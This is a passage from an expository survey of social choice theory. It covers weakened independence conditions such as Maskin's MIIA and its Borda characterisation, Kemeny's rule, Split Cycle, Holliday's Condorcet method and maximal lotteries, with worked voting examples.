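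This consequence makes more sense if Maskin monotonicity is only a test of what a designer can enforce. Voter 2's change gives nobody a new reason to object to a, so any Nash equilibrium that led to a before the change is still an equilibrium, whether or not c now deserves to win.

That result holds whatever one thinks about fairness, but it assumes that voters may settle in any Nash equilibrium. If voters think ahead and know one another's rankings, the two-stage game for these profiles elects a before the change and c after it. A designer who can rely on voters to meet those conditions may ignore Maskin monotonicity. Otherwise, a may stay in office after c has become the Condorcet winner. That would be a failure of the mechanism and would give no reason to think that a should have won.

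## Weakening independence to admit strength of preference, 2020 to 2025

In 2020, Maskin proposed weakening pairwise IIA instead of abandoning it. He wanted to keep its protection against vote-splitting while allowing strength of preference to count. His weaker condition leads to the Borda count and, like Arrow's condition, conflicts with Condorcet's principle.

### What a third alternative can reveal

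In Maskin's example, 45 per cent of voters change their ballots from xzy to xyz, while the other 55 per cent keep the ranking yxz.

| Profile | 45% | 55% | Points for x | Points for y | Points for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | xzy | yxz | 245 | 210 | 145 |
| Second | xyz | yxz | 245 | 255 | 100 |

The totals are per hundred voters, with 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. The Borda count violates pairwise IIA because it ranks x above y in the first profile and y above x in the second, although no voter has changed the order of x and y. A Condorcet-consistent rule elects y in both profiles, because 55 per cent of the voters rank it first.

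A defender of the Borda count can reply that z's position is evidence of how strongly the 45 per cent prefer x to y. If they rank z between x and y, they may well see a large gap between the two. The gap may be smaller when they rank z below both, so they have less to lose if y wins.

Maskin later turned this reply into a proof. He imagined an observer who has no way of telling the three alternatives apart in advance. The observer supposes that a voter's utilities for x, y and z come from some unknown probability distribution, and that this distribution would be the same if the alternatives swapped names. Suppose a voter's three utilities are 10, 6 and 0. The observer must then consider every way of assigning these numbers to x, y and z equally likely. The gap between x and y depends on where z falls:

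| Place of z | Gap between x and y |
|---|---|
| First | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Second | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Third | 10 − 6 = 4 |

For any three different utilities, the gap between x and y is largest when z is in the middle. Each set of utilities is equally likely to occur with any ranking, so the expected gap is larger when z lies between x and y. The observer can't infer anything about the gap from whether z is above both or below both. With utilities of 10, 3 and 0, the gap would be 3 if z came first and 7 if it came third, the opposite of the pattern in the table.

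People usually know a good deal about the candidates in an election, but Maskin argues that a society may choose its voting rule long before it knows which alternatives the rule will be used to compare.

### Maskin's modified condition

Maskin called his condition *modified independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or MIIA. It requires the social ranking of x and y to be the same in two profiles if, in both profiles, every voter ranks x and y in the same order and places the same number of alternatives between them. Pairwise IIA lacks the second condition, so it restricts voting rules more. In Maskin's example, 45 per cent of the voters move z out from between x and y, so MIIA allows the social ranking of x and y to change.

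The Borda count satisfies MIIA because a ballot that ranks x two places above y adds 2 points to x's lead over y, wherever the two appear on the ballot. In the first profile, x's lead is 2 × 45 − 55 = 35 points. In the second, it is 45 − 55 = −10. Plurality and runoffs violate MIIA because a candidate such as Rubio can split the vote without being ranked between the other two on any ballot.

The 2020 version applied only if the same alternatives lay between x and y on each ballot, whereas the later version requires only the same number. The later version therefore applies to more profiles and is a stronger condition. With three alternatives, the two versions are equivalent.

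### The theorem

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, which appeared in print in 2025, treats the electorate as a continuum and considers social welfare functions with an unrestricted domain. Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only one that satisfies MIIA, anonymity, neutrality and these three conditions:

- *Positive responsiveness*: May's condition, applied to the social ranking of each pair. Added support for x against y must never lower x relative to y, and must put x ahead if the two were tied.
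- *Ranking consistency*: if the rule gives each of several separate groups of voters the same ranking, without ties, then the alternative at the top of that ranking must also be alone at the top when the groups vote together.
- *Continuity*: if x ranks at least as high as y at every one of a series of profiles that approach some limit, it must also do so at the limit.

The economist Peyton Young had already characterised the Borda count in 1974, using a stronger condition than ranking consistency. If a rule puts an alternative at the top for each of several groups, Young's condition requires the rule to put it at the top for all of them together, even when the groups' rankings differ lower down. Young showed a year later that only rules that give points for places satisfy this condition along with anonymity and neutrality, which excludes every Condorcet-consistent rule. Ranking consistency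 is much weaker, and Condorcet-consistent rules such as Kemeny's and Copeland's satisfy it, as does minimax when there are three alternatives.

Maskin describes continuity as a condition that virtually all rules meet, but Copeland's rule is an exception. Suppose x beats z, z beats y and y beats x, so that Copeland's rule ties all three. If x's majority over z shrinks until that contest is even, x suddenly drops below y. This exception matters little, because the theorem uses continuity to settle cases where Borda scores are equal, and Maskin suspects that a version for strict social preferences would hold without it.

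### The proof on Condorcet's cycle

The proof is short when voters' rankings are limited to xyz, yzx and zxy. Suppose first that a third of the voters have each ranking. The renaming argument that ruled out a single winner at this cycle also applies to the social ranking. If x ranked above y, anonymity and neutrality would also put y above z and z above x, which is a cycle. Ranking y above x would give the reverse cycle, so x and y must tie.

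Whatever the shares, only the voters with yzx prefer y to x, and all of them place z between the two. Everyone else ranks x directly above y. By MIIA, the social ranking of x and y depends only on the share of voters with yzx, so x and y tie whenever that share is one third. Positive responsiveness puts x ahead when the share is smaller and y ahead when it is larger. The Borda count ranks x and y the same way on these ballots.

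The argument uses neither ranking consistency nor continuity. It also works with pairwise IIA in place of MIIA, because on these three rankings a voter's order of x and y determines whether z lies between them. The first step rules out majority comparison, because x and y tie there even though two thirds of the voters prefer x.

### The proof for all rankings

When voters may submit any of the six rankings of x, y and z, the proof starts from four profiles at which x and y must tie.

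| Voters who rank x higher | Voters who rank y higher | Why x and y tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3, by one place | 1/3, by two places | The voters can form the cycle xyz, yzx, zxy |
| 1/3, by two places | 2/3, by one place | The voters can form the reverse cycle |
| 1/2, by two places | 1/2, by two places | x and y can swap names |
| 1/2, by one place | 1/2, by one place | x and y can swap names |

Whenever x and y have equal Borda scores, the voters' gaps between x and y are a mixture of these four patterns. Maskin therefore had to show that a mixture of ties is also a tie. Ranking consistency doesn't imply this directly, because it applies only to rankings without ties. He changed a few ballots in each of the four profiles so that all four gave the same strict ranking, with x at the top. Ranking consistency then puts x at the top in the mixture. Other small changes put y at the top. As the changes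 shrink to zero, continuity requires x to rank at least as high as y and y at least as high as x, so they tie.

Positive responsiveness settles the remaining profiles. Suppose x has the higher Borda score but a rule ranks y at least as high. If we gradually change ballots in y's favour until the scores are equal, the rule must then rank y strictly above x. This contradicts the earlier result that x and y tie whenever their scores are equal. Maskin extended the proof to more alternatives by adding them one at a time.

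### Three candidates and more than three

With three candidates, the theorem fails without ranking consistency. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed a rule that meets all the other conditions and sometimes reverses the Borda ranking. The rule divides the six rankings into the cycle xyz, yzx, zxy and the reverse cycle xzy, zyx, yxz. Each ballot gives the usual Borda points, multiplied by the sum of 2 and the share of voters whose ballots belong to the same cycle, so ballots in the more popular cycle count for more.

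Gendler's example has 31 voters. These ballots fit its numbers:

| Voters | Ranking | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | xyz | 2 + 27/31 = 89/31 |
| 8 | yzx | 2 + 27/31 = 89/31 |
| 4 | yxz | 2 + 4/31 = 66/31 |

The ordinary Borda count, with 2, 1 and 0 points, puts y ahead of x by 43 to 42. With the multipliers, and leaving out the common denominator of 31, x wins by 3,646 to 3,643. The rule satisfies MIIA because the order of x and y and the gap between them show which cycle a ballot belongs to. x is either one place above y or two places below in the first cycle, and either two places above or one below in the reverse cycle.

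A fourth candidate breaks this pattern. The ballot xwyz puts x two places above y but y only one place above z, so the two gaps would need different multipliers on the same ballot. Gendler (2025) proved in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* that, with more than three candidates and a finite number of voters, only three rules satisfy MIIA, anonymity and neutrality: the Borda count, its exact reverse, and the rule that always ties everyone. The Pareto principle eliminates the last two, so Maskin's other conditions are unnecessary.

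Gendler's proof links comparisons between different pairs of candidates. If a ballot puts x two places above y, and y one place above z, then it puts x three places above z. Take the ballots xwzy, zwyx and ywxz. x is three places above y on the first, one place below on the second and two places below on the third. The positions of y relative to z are the same three in a different order, and so are those of z relative to x. If x ranked above y in the final ranking, then y would have to rank above z and z above x, which is impossible. Ranking y above x fails for the same reason, so all three tie. With longer chains of this kind, Gendler showed that any two candidates with equal Borda scores must tie, and that all profiles where x has a lower score than y must give the same result for x against y.

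For an infinite electorate, the result also requires the rule to be measurable, which follows from either the Pareto principle or positive responsiveness. Without measurability, the axiom of choice allows rules that nobody could use in practice.

Maskin asked whether his characterisation extends to finite electorates. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) shows that it does if one replaces continuity with a new axiom, which requires a rule not to be overly sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences.

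### MIIA against Condorcet consistency

The Borda count isn't Condorcet-consistent, so these theorems imply that no Condorcet-consistent social welfare function satisfies all their conditions. A direct argument shows that MIIA alone is incompatible with Condorcet consistency. It starts with the cycle xyz, yzx, zxy and proceeds by changing one ballot at a time.

| Pair | Change of ballot | New profile | Condorcet winner | Ranking at the cycle |
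|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | Voter 3: zxy to xyz | xyz, yzx, xyz | x | x above y |
| y and z | Voter 1: xyz to yzx | yzx, yzx, zxy | y | y above z |
| z and x | Voter 2: yzx to zxy | xyz, zxy, zxy | z | z above x |

In the first row, voter 3 ranks x directly above y both before and after the change, and the other ballots stay the same. MIIA therefore requires the same social ranking of x and y at both profiles. Since x is the Condorcet winner at the new profile, it ranks above y there, so it must also rank above y at the cycle. By the same argument, the other two rows require y above z and z above x at the cycle, and no ranking can satisfy all three.

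The corresponding proof for pairwise IIA moved the third alternative, z, to the bottom of every ballot. MIIA doesn't allow this for voter 2, who ranks z between y and x, but the argument still works if voter 2's ballot is unchanged.

Each Condorcet winner in the table is also the first choice of two of the three voters. A rule that satisfies MIIA therefore cannot even guarantee that a candidate ranked first by two thirds of voters will finish alone at the top. The Borda count does not do so in the first row, where x and y tie on 4 points each. Maskin's relaxation allows an attractive solution to Arrow's problem, but not a Condorcet-consistent one.

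### How well position measures intensity

Maskin's inference concerns average strength of preference. A voter who ranks the alternatives xzy may think all three nearly equal, while a voter who ranks them xyz may love x and detest the other two. This isn't a serious objection in a large election, where individual differences may largely cancel out.

For three alternatives, the observer's assumption even supports the Borda count's weights. If z isn't between x and y, it is equally likely to be above or below them. In the example with utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the gap between x and y is then 6 or 4, which averages 5, half the gap when z is in the middle. The two smaller gaps always add up to the larger one, so a two-place gap is worth twice a one-place gap on average. With four alternatives, the same calculation makes a two-place gap worth between one and a half and three times a one-place gap,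 depending on how the utilities cluster, so Borda's equal steps need an extra assumption about how utilities are distributed.

MIIA also prevents a society from using better information about strength of preference, if it has any. Suppose surveys found that most voters feel strongly about their favourite and care little about the order of the rest. The step from first to second place should then count for more than the step from second to third, but MIIA requires a rule to count them equally.

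Another difficulty is that the observer compares gaps within one voter's mind, whereas an election has to weigh voters against one another. Under the Borda count, one voter who ranks x two places above y offsets two voters who rank y one place above x. Maskin acknowledges that none of his conditions includes such comparisons between people, and says they emerge from the conditions together. Anonymity is probably a large part of the reason, since it gives equal gaps on different ballots the same effect even if the result matters far more to one voter than to another.

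Maskin rejects asking voters directly how strongly they feel, rather than inferring it from their rankings, because nobody can check the answers. If a voter says he prefers x to y, we can offer him the choice and see which he takes, but no similar test exists for the strength of his preference. Offering him lotteries reveals his attitude to risk instead, which has doubtful moral relevance when the alternatives involve no uncertainty. Voters could also exaggerate how strongly they feel to gain an advantage, even when there are only two candidates.

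### Whether intensity should count

Maskin allows that strength of preference may have no place in political elections, but he points out that Arrow's framework also covers welfare economics, where the alternatives are policies and strength of preference is central. His case for MIIA is stronger there, because few people think a policy's effect on welfare depends only on how many people prefer it.

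A defender of majority rule can say that each citizen's preference between x and y should count equally, however strongly the citizen holds it. The Borda count follows this principle when there are only two candidates. If x and y stand alone and 55 per cent prefer y, y wins, even if the other 45 per cent care intensely about the result. A supporter of the Borda count must therefore explain why strength of preference should begin to matter when a third candidate joins the ballot. The best answer is probably that evidence of strength becomes available only then, but this makes the minority's influence depend on who else is standing.

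One can also argue for x in Maskin's first profile without appealing to intensity. Every voter ranks x first or second, whereas 45 per cent rank y last. Someone who values broad acceptability could prefer x for that reason, even though choosing it overrules a majority's first choice.

The Borda count departs from majority rule only to a limited extent. The January 2025 Marginal Revolution blog post *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* cites Saari's finding that the Borda count is the only rule based on points for places that always ranks a Condorcet winner above a candidate who loses to every other. It ranks them in this order because a candidate's Borda points add up their votes across pairwise contests, and a Condorcet winner gets more than half of those votes while a candidate who loses every contest gets fewer than half.

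### Added candidates and false evidence

Maskin's first profile has another interpretation. On every ballot, z comes directly below x. Suppose that x and y were originally the only candidates, and y was going to win by 55 to 45. The party behind x then nominates z, a slightly inferior version of x. The ballots become xzy and yxz, and x wins the Borda count by 245 to 210, even though no voter's feelings about x and y have changed.

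Researchers call a candidate like z a *clone*. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) uses the Borda count as an example of a rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and consistency but whose result can change when a clone enters. Dowding's organiser exploited this weakness by adding four alcoholic drinks to help beer defeat coffee.

An observer who knew that z was a copy of x would not treat the three alternatives as interchangeable. Maskin could correctly answer that a society choosing a rule in advance cannot know which candidates will have clones, and that his inference still holds on average across elections. But in this election every ballot ranks x and z next to each other, which is good evidence that z is a clone. MIIA prevents a rule from using that evidence when it compares x with y, because only the number of alternatives between x and y may matter.

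Marginal Revolution concludes from Maskin's theorem that the Borda count avoids spoilers. It does avoid spoilers in Maskin's sense, which take first places when they enter. But a losing candidate's entry can still change the winner, as when z turns a victory for y into a victory for x. In this example the clone helps the candidate it resembles, whereas under plurality a clone tends to hurt that candidate.

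Voters can also create misleading evidence by misreporting their rankings. In Maskin's second profile, the 45 per cent truly rank xyz, and y wins by 255 to 245. If voters making up 11 of those 45 percentage points report xzy instead, y falls to 244 and x wins. This would not work under a Condorcet-consistent rule, because a majority ranks y first. If y's supporters foresee the tactic, they can report yzx. When everyone on both sides misreports in this way, y gets 210 points, z gets 200 and x gets 190, so z finishes 10 points behind y even though every voter truly ranks z last.

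Marginal Revolution also cites Saari's finding that the Borda count is among the least manipulable rules by some reasonable measures. But a voter who moves z between x and y, as in this example, falsifies the information that Maskin wants a rule to use. Maskin rejects numerical ratings partly because voters would exaggerate them, and moving z this way also exaggerates a preference.

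## Weakening independence while keeping the Condorcet winner, 1978 to 2025

No Condorcet-consistent social welfare function satisfies MIIA, so other theorists have looked for weaker independence conditions that a rule can satisfy while always electing the Condorcet winner when one exists. When there is a majority cycle, their rules must let third candidates affect how two others are ranked. The proposals differ mainly in when they allow this.

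### Kemeny's rule and neighbours in the ranking

Young and Levenglick, in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977; final journal version 1978), wanted to combine Condorcet's principle with a property of the Borda count. They called a rule *consistent* if, whenever it gives two separate groups of voters some of the same results, it gives the combined group exactly those shared results.

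No Condorcet-consistent rule for choosing winners has this property. Suppose six voters form two copies of the cycle abc, bca, cab, and a is among the winners. Three other voters have the rankings acb, acb and cab, so a is their Condorcet winner. The property requires a to win alone when all nine vote together. But c then beats both a and b by 5 to 4, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must choose c. Renaming the candidates gives the same contradiction if b or c is among the winners for the first group.

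The conflict disappears if consistency applies to whole rankings. Kemeny's rule returns three rankings, abc, bca and cab, for the six voters and only acb for the other three. The two results have no ranking in common, so consistency doesn't restrict the result for all nine voters. Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral and consistent rule for choosing rankings that satisfies a version of Condorcet's principle for neighbours in a ranking. If a majority prefers x to y, the rule may not return a ranking with y directly above x. If x and y tie and are neighbours in a returned ranking, the rule must also return the ranking with the two swapped. A Condorcet winner must then come first, because it beats any alternative that could be directly above it.

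The same restriction to neighbours gives a weaker form of independence. *Local independence*, which Electowiki's *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives* credits to Young and Levenglick, requires alternatives in consecutive places in the social ranking to keep their order when all the others are removed. It is enough to check that removing either the first or the last alternative leaves the order of the rest unchanged.

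Kemeny's rule satisfies this condition because it chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with voters. Rearranging a block of consecutive alternatives in that ranking affects only disagreements over pairs inside the block, since every other alternative stays above all its members or below all of them. No other order of the block can have fewer disagreements, because adopting it would then lower the total for the whole ranking, which is already as low as possible.

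In the lopsided cycle, where 35 per cent of voters rank abc, 33 per cent bca and 32 per cent cab, the Kemeny ranking is abc. If c drops out, a stays above b, and if a drops out, b stays above c. But if b drops out, c moves above a, because 65 per cent of voters prefer c to a. Local independence allows this because a and c were not adjacent in the ranking. The Borda count fails local independence even without a cycle, because removing the last-placed candidate can reverse the order of the other two.

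Local independence also limits how results can change between profiles, which was Arrow's concern. Suppose x and y are neighbours in the social ranking at two profiles, and each voter ranks them the same way in both. Removing the other candidates leaves the same two-candidate election each time, so the social order of x and y must also be the same unless they tie. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young showed that a slight weakening of Arrow's condition characterises the method, and traced its rudimentary form to Condorcet.

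So under Kemeny's rule, only the votes on x and y settle their order if they are neighbours in the final ranking. This protection is modest, because the other candidates help determine which candidates are neighbours. It also doesn't make the rule Maskin monotonic. If the 33 per cent in the lopsided cycle change their ballots from bca to cba, no candidate rises above a, but c becomes the Condorcet winner and is elected instead of a.

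### Candidates outside the top cycle

A different requirement is that removing candidates outside the top cycle should not change the result. These candidates lose to everyone in the top cycle, so they seem to have the weakest claim to influence the result.

Kemeny's rule meets this requirement. If its ranking placed a candidate outside the top cycle directly above a member, swapping the two would reduce the number of disagreements with voters, because a majority prefers the member. The members of the top cycle therefore take the first places in the ranking, and by local independence they keep their order when the other candidates are removed. Dasgupta and Maskin's random draw from the top cycle also meets the requirement.

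Minimax can elect a candidate outside the top cycle, so removing such a candidate can change the result. Suppose 99 voters divide equally among the rankings abc, bca and cab, and in each group 17 voters put a fourth candidate, d, last and 16 put d first. Then d loses to each of the others by 51 to 48. But a, b and c each lose one contest by 66 to 33, so minimax elects d, the only candidate outside the top cycle. If d withdraws, the other three tie.

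This requirement keeps the idea that candidates who lose to all the serious contenders should not affect the result. It does not restrict the outcome in the lopsided cycle, because all three candidates belong to the top cycle.

### When a majority is enough for defeat

In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2021) asked when one candidate should count as *defeating* another. Their rules return a list of defeats instead of a complete ranking, and the undefeated candidates are the winners. If several are undefeated, a further procedure has to break the tie.

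They think Arrow's condition overlooks the difference between profiles such as these:

| Profile | a against b | Other majorities |
|---|---|---|
| abc, bac, cab | a wins 2–1 | a beats c, b beats c |
| abc, bca, cab | a wins 2–1 | b beats c, c beats a |

In the first profile, the majority preferences form no cycle, and it is natural to say that a defeats b. In the second, the votes on a and b are the same, but the majority preference for a over b is part of a cycle. If the rule treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, a can defeat b only if b also defeats c and c defeats a, which leaves no winner. Holliday and Pacuit conclude that we should withdraw the judgement that a defeats b in the second profile. They compare this to calling someone tall, which can depend on who else is in the group even though the person's height does not.

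Their replacement condition uses *margins*. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x minus the number who prefer y. *Coherent IIA* says:

Suppose x defeats y at profile P. Let P′ be a profile with the same voters, each of whom ranks x against y as in P, and suppose that the majority margins at P′ can be obtained from those at P by some combination of

- removing candidates other than x and y, and
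- reducing or eliminating margins in contests other than the one between x and y.

Then x still defeats y at P′.

These changes can weaken or break majority cycles but cannot create or strengthen them. Third candidates may therefore cancel a defeat only by making the majorities less coherent. Holliday and Pacuit object to MIIA, as they do to Arrow's condition, because it can require a defeat to survive when a cycle appears.

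Holliday and Pacuit also answer Patty and Penn, who defended pairwise IIA by asking whether one voter should be able to change the result between a and b by moving c. In the table, one voter's swap of a and c turns the first profile into the second, and Holliday and Pacuit think that such a change should matter. They explain why the result should change, but voters can still manipulate it. A voter whose true ranking is bac can report bca, which turns a win for a into a three-way tie that b might win.

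### Split Cycle

The rule that Holliday and Pacuit recommend, *Split Cycle*, treats every majority win as a defeat unless it is the weakest link in some cycle:

1. In each majority cycle, find the win or wins with the smallest margin.
2. After doing this for all cycles, discard those wins. Every remaining majority win is a defeat.

For the lopsided cycle, the results per hundred voters are:

| Contest | Votes | Margin | Result |
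|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 67–33 | 34 | a defeats b |
| b against c | 68–32 | 36 | b defeats c |
| c against a | 65–35 | 30 | discarded |

So candidate a is undefeated and wins, as Condorcet's advice for cycles would imply. In the three-voter cycle all the margins are equal, so Split Cycle discards all three wins and leaves a three-way tie. A Condorcet winner loses to nobody, so it belongs to no majority cycle and therefore defeats every other candidate under Split Cycle.

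At least one candidate is always undefeated. If every candidate were defeated, we could trace the defeats backwards until they formed a majority cycle, but Split Cycle would already have discarded the weakest win in that cycle. Steve Eppley in 2000 and Jobst Heitzig in 2004 had described closely related ideas on an election-methods mailing list, but Holliday and Pacuit learned about these ideas only after writing their own work.

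Their main theorem concerns rules that satisfy six conditions:

- The rule is anonymous and neutral.
- Somebody is always undefeated.
- Replacing each voter with two identical voters preserves every defeat.
- When there are only two candidates, extra support for one of them never cancels its defeat of the other.
- Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings changes no defeats.
- The rule satisfies Coherent IIA.

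Split Cycle satisfies all six, and it recognises every defeat that any other such rule recognises, so no other such rule can eliminate more candidates. A rule under which nobody ever defeats anybody also satisfies all six.

The lopsided cycle illustrates the proof. Suppose some rule that meets the conditions lets c defeat a. If we reduce the other two margins from 34 and 36 to 30, Coherent IIA preserves this defeat. The cycle is now symmetrical, so anonymity and neutrality require a to defeat b and b to defeat c, which leaves nobody undefeated. (The conditions about adding and duplicating voters let us construct suitable ballots.) We can't use the same argument to rule out a's defeat of b, because that margin is 34, and Coherent IIA doesn't allow us to raise c's margin over a from 30 to match it.

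### Which of Arrow's conditions Split Cycle gives up

Split Cycle accepts every profile, satisfies the Pareto principle and has no dictator. It violates pairwise IIA, and its output need not be a ranking. In the lopsided cycle, for example, a defeats b and b defeats c, but a does not defeat c. The defeats never form a cycle, so at least one candidate is always undefeated and can be chosen as a winner.

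Neither concession would be enough alone. Coherent IIA implies that if x defeats y at one profile, y cannot defeat x at another where every voter ranks the two as before. Nick Baigent proved in 1987 that with four or more candidates, any social welfare function that satisfies this weaker condition and the Pareto principle gives some voter a veto, meaning that y cannot defeat x whenever that voter prefers x to y. Only one voter can have this power, so the function doesn't treat voters equally.

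Julian Blau and Rajat Deb had shown in 1977 that pairwise IIA gives some group of voters a veto even if we require only that defeats not form a cycle. Their result also assumes that the rule is neutral and that added support never hurts a candidate. If we divide the voters into at least as many groups as there are candidates, at least one group can block any defeat that its members unanimously oppose. With five candidates and an anonymous rule, any fifth of the electorate that preferred y could therefore stop x from defeating y, even if everyone else preferred x.

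The weakened form of Arrow's condition allows third candidates to suspend one candidate's defeat of another but never to reverse it. Third candidates can still affect which of the two wins. In the lopsided cycle a wins, although c beats a head to head. If the 33 per cent who rank bca switch to cba, c wins, although nobody has changed the order of a and c. Holliday and Pacuit would not call this a reversal, because a never defeated c and won only because b defeated c. The distinction may seem slight to a voter who cares which of the two takes office. The same change shows that Split Cycle fails Maskin monotonicity, since a stops winning although no voter has moved another candidate above a.

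### Losing candidates who change the winner

Coherent IIA does more to prevent spoilers. *Immunity to spoilers* requires that *a* still win when *b* runs if *a* would win without *b*, a majority prefers *a* to *b*, and *b* loses. The example of Kasich and Rubio supports this requirement.

Holliday and Pacuit's example is the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, which used instant runoff voting, a method that repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Bob Kiss won, although majorities preferred Andy Montroll to every other candidate. Montroll would have beaten Kiss if the Republican, Kurt Wright, had not run. Wright lost, and a majority preferred Montroll to him, so he was a spoiler in this sense.

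Split Cycle prevents this for any number of candidates. Suppose a is undefeated without b, and a majority prefers a to b. When b runs, b cannot defeat a, since a defeat requires a majority. If another candidate c defeated a, Coherent IIA would preserve that defeat after b's removal, which contradicts the assumption that a is undefeated without b.

The guarantee doesn't help c in the lopsided cycle, where b's entry makes a the winner, because a majority prefers b to c.

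### Elections with four or five finalists

Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, looked for a rule that would be easy to explain to voters in public elections. Alaska, for example, sends four candidates from a first round to a general election decided by instant runoff. Holliday knew of only two elections without a Condorcet winner among more than 300 American political elections with ranked ballots and at least three listed candidates, which makes it hard to justify a complicated backup rule for when there is no such winner.

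Holliday's rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. If several candidates tie, the one with the smallest head-to-head loss wins. A variant breaks ties using only the contests among the tied candidates. If one of them beats all the others, that candidate wins. Otherwise, the winner is the one with the smallest loss to another tied candidate.

With four candidates, the two rules disagree only in one very rare kind of cycle, which the following margins produce. Debord proved in 1987 that every such list of even margins can be produced by some set of ballots.

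| Winner of the contest | Loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | 2 |
| a | c | 10 |
| b | c | 12 |
| b | d | 6 |
| c | d | 8 |
| d | a | 4 |

Here a and b have two wins each, while c and d have one each. Holliday's rule elects b, whose loss by 2 is smaller than a's loss by 4. The variant elects a, because a beats b.

Suppose d now beats c and no other contest changes. Then a, b and d have two wins each and form a cycle. Both rules elect b, because its loss by 2 is the smallest. Under the variant, changing only the result between c and d therefore changes the winner from a to b. *Independence of irrelevant defeats* forbids this. It requires that if a is the sole winner and the only change is to a margin that involves neither a nor b, then b does not become the sole winner. Holliday adapted it from a condition in Ariel Rubinstein's 1980 work on Copeland's rule.

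The original margins also show that the variant allows spoilers. Without c, the other three form a cycle and b wins. When c enters, the variant elects a, even though b beats c by 12. Holliday's rule elects b in both cases.

Five conditions single out Holliday's rule among those that depend only on margins. They apply to elections with up to four candidates in which no two contests have the same margin:

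- *Proximity to Condorcet*: x may not win alone if improving one of y's margins by some amount would make y the Condorcet winner, while improving all of x's margins by that amount would not do the same for x.
- *Independence of irrelevant defeats*.
- *Win monotonicity*: a sole winner still wins if one of its victories and one of a rival's victories over some other candidate grow by the same amount.
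- *Win dominance*: y may not win alone if x beats y and also beats everyone y beats, by at least as much.
- *Rare ties*: if all the margins differ, there is only one winner.

The first condition also counts against the variant in the example. If b's margin against a rose by three votes, b would be the Condorcet winner, but a would still lose to d even if a's margin rose by three votes in every contest. Minimax satisfies every condition except win dominance, which Holliday considers the least compelling of the five, so the theorem is not a strong argument against minimax.

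With five finalists, each candidate may have two wins and two losses. Suppose a loses by 6 and by 2, b loses twice by 4, and every other loss is larger. An earlier version of Holliday's rule compared the tied candidates' worst losses and would elect b. The 2025 version compares their smallest losses and elects a, who is closest to having more wins than anyone else. Holliday proved a similar theorem for up to five candidates. It replaces proximity to Condorcet with proximity to having more wins than anyone else, and adds immunity to spoilers.

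Independence of irrelevant defeats and local independence preserve different parts of Arrow's idea. Kemeny's rule satisfies local independence but violates independence of irrelevant defeats. In the four-candidate example, it ranks the candidates abcd and elects a, but after the result between c and d changes, it ranks them bdac and elects b.

Like a league table, Holliday's rule lets a candidate's record against third parties count. It only prevents a contest between c and d from changing the winner from a to b. With three candidates the condition imposes nothing, because every contest involves at least one of the two candidates being compared. The rule therefore elects a in the lopsided cycle and c after the change from bca to cba. Maskin monotonicity forbids this, because a loses only through a change in the contest between b and c.

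### Lotteries over winners

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, keep a form of Arrow's independence condition but have the group choose a lottery over candidates, such as an equal chance for each of a, b and c.

Social preferences no longer have to be transitive. In the three-voter cycle, society still prefers a to b, b to c and c to a when they are compared as certain outcomes, as pairwise IIA and Condorcet consistency require. But there is a lottery to which society prefers no other. Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1971 that a best outcome of this kind exists if preferences are continuous and convex. Continuity means that very small changes in a lottery don't reverse a strict preference, and convexity means that mixing lotteries preserves preferences.

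The first of two theorems assumes at least four candidates and a domain rich enough to include many kinds of preferences. Under these assumptions, anonymity, independence and the Pareto principle are compatible only if each voter prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to produce the better winner, in that voter's view, when one winner is drawn from each. The second theorem assumes at least five candidates and voters with these preferences. Only one anonymous social welfare function then satisfies independence and the Pareto principle. It ranks one lottery above another if a randomly drawn voter is more likely to prefer the winner drawn from the first lottery than the winner drawn from the second.

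This extends Condorcet's principle directly. If x is the Condorcet winner, a majority prefers x to any other candidate a lottery could produce, so society prefers electing x for certain to every other lottery. If there is no Condorcet winner, the best lottery is one that gets, on average, at least as many votes as any rival candidate. In the lopsided cycle, this lottery elects a with probability 36 per cent, b with 30 per cent and c with 34 per cent. Against a, for instance, the lottery's 34 per cent chance of c adds 0.34 × 30 = 10.2 votes to its average margin and its 30 per cent chance of b subtracts 0.30 × 34 = 10.2, so the average margin is zero.

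Germain Kreweras described such *maximal lotteries* in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015). Chance isn't always necessary, because the same mathematics can divide money. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates consider four budgets:

| Delegates | Ranking of the budgets |
|---|---|
| 25 | ABCD |
| 20 | BACD |
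| 45 | CADB |
| 10 | DBCA |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The best mixture is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C, and it stays the best if someone withdraws D.

This rule keeps more of Arrow's condition than the other proposals do. Society's comparison of lotteries over a and b depends only on how voters compare such lotteries, whatever they think of c. The rule also satisfies a form of contraction IIA, because a lottery that is best in a larger set stays best in any smaller set that contains it. The Borda count had to violate one of these two conditions after a candidate's death. But independence applies only to the set of all lotteries over some group of candidates. Brandl and Brandt note that extending it to every convex set of lotteries would make their conditions incompatible again.

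The restriction on voters' preferences is a serious drawback. A voter who ranks abc must prefer a 51 per cent chance of a and a 49 per cent chance of c to the certainty of b, even if c would be a disaster. A single voter's preferences can also form a cycle. A voter who ranks abcd prefers c for certain to a lottery with a 2/5 chance of a and a 3/5 chance of d, prefers that lottery to one with a 3/5 chance of b and a 2/5 chance of d, and prefers this last lottery to c for certain.

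Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people do choose this way. They also show that if voters and society must maximise expected utility instead, an anonymous solution exists only when each voter divides the candidates into at most two levels. The rule then reduces to *approval voting*, which elects the candidate the most voters approve of.

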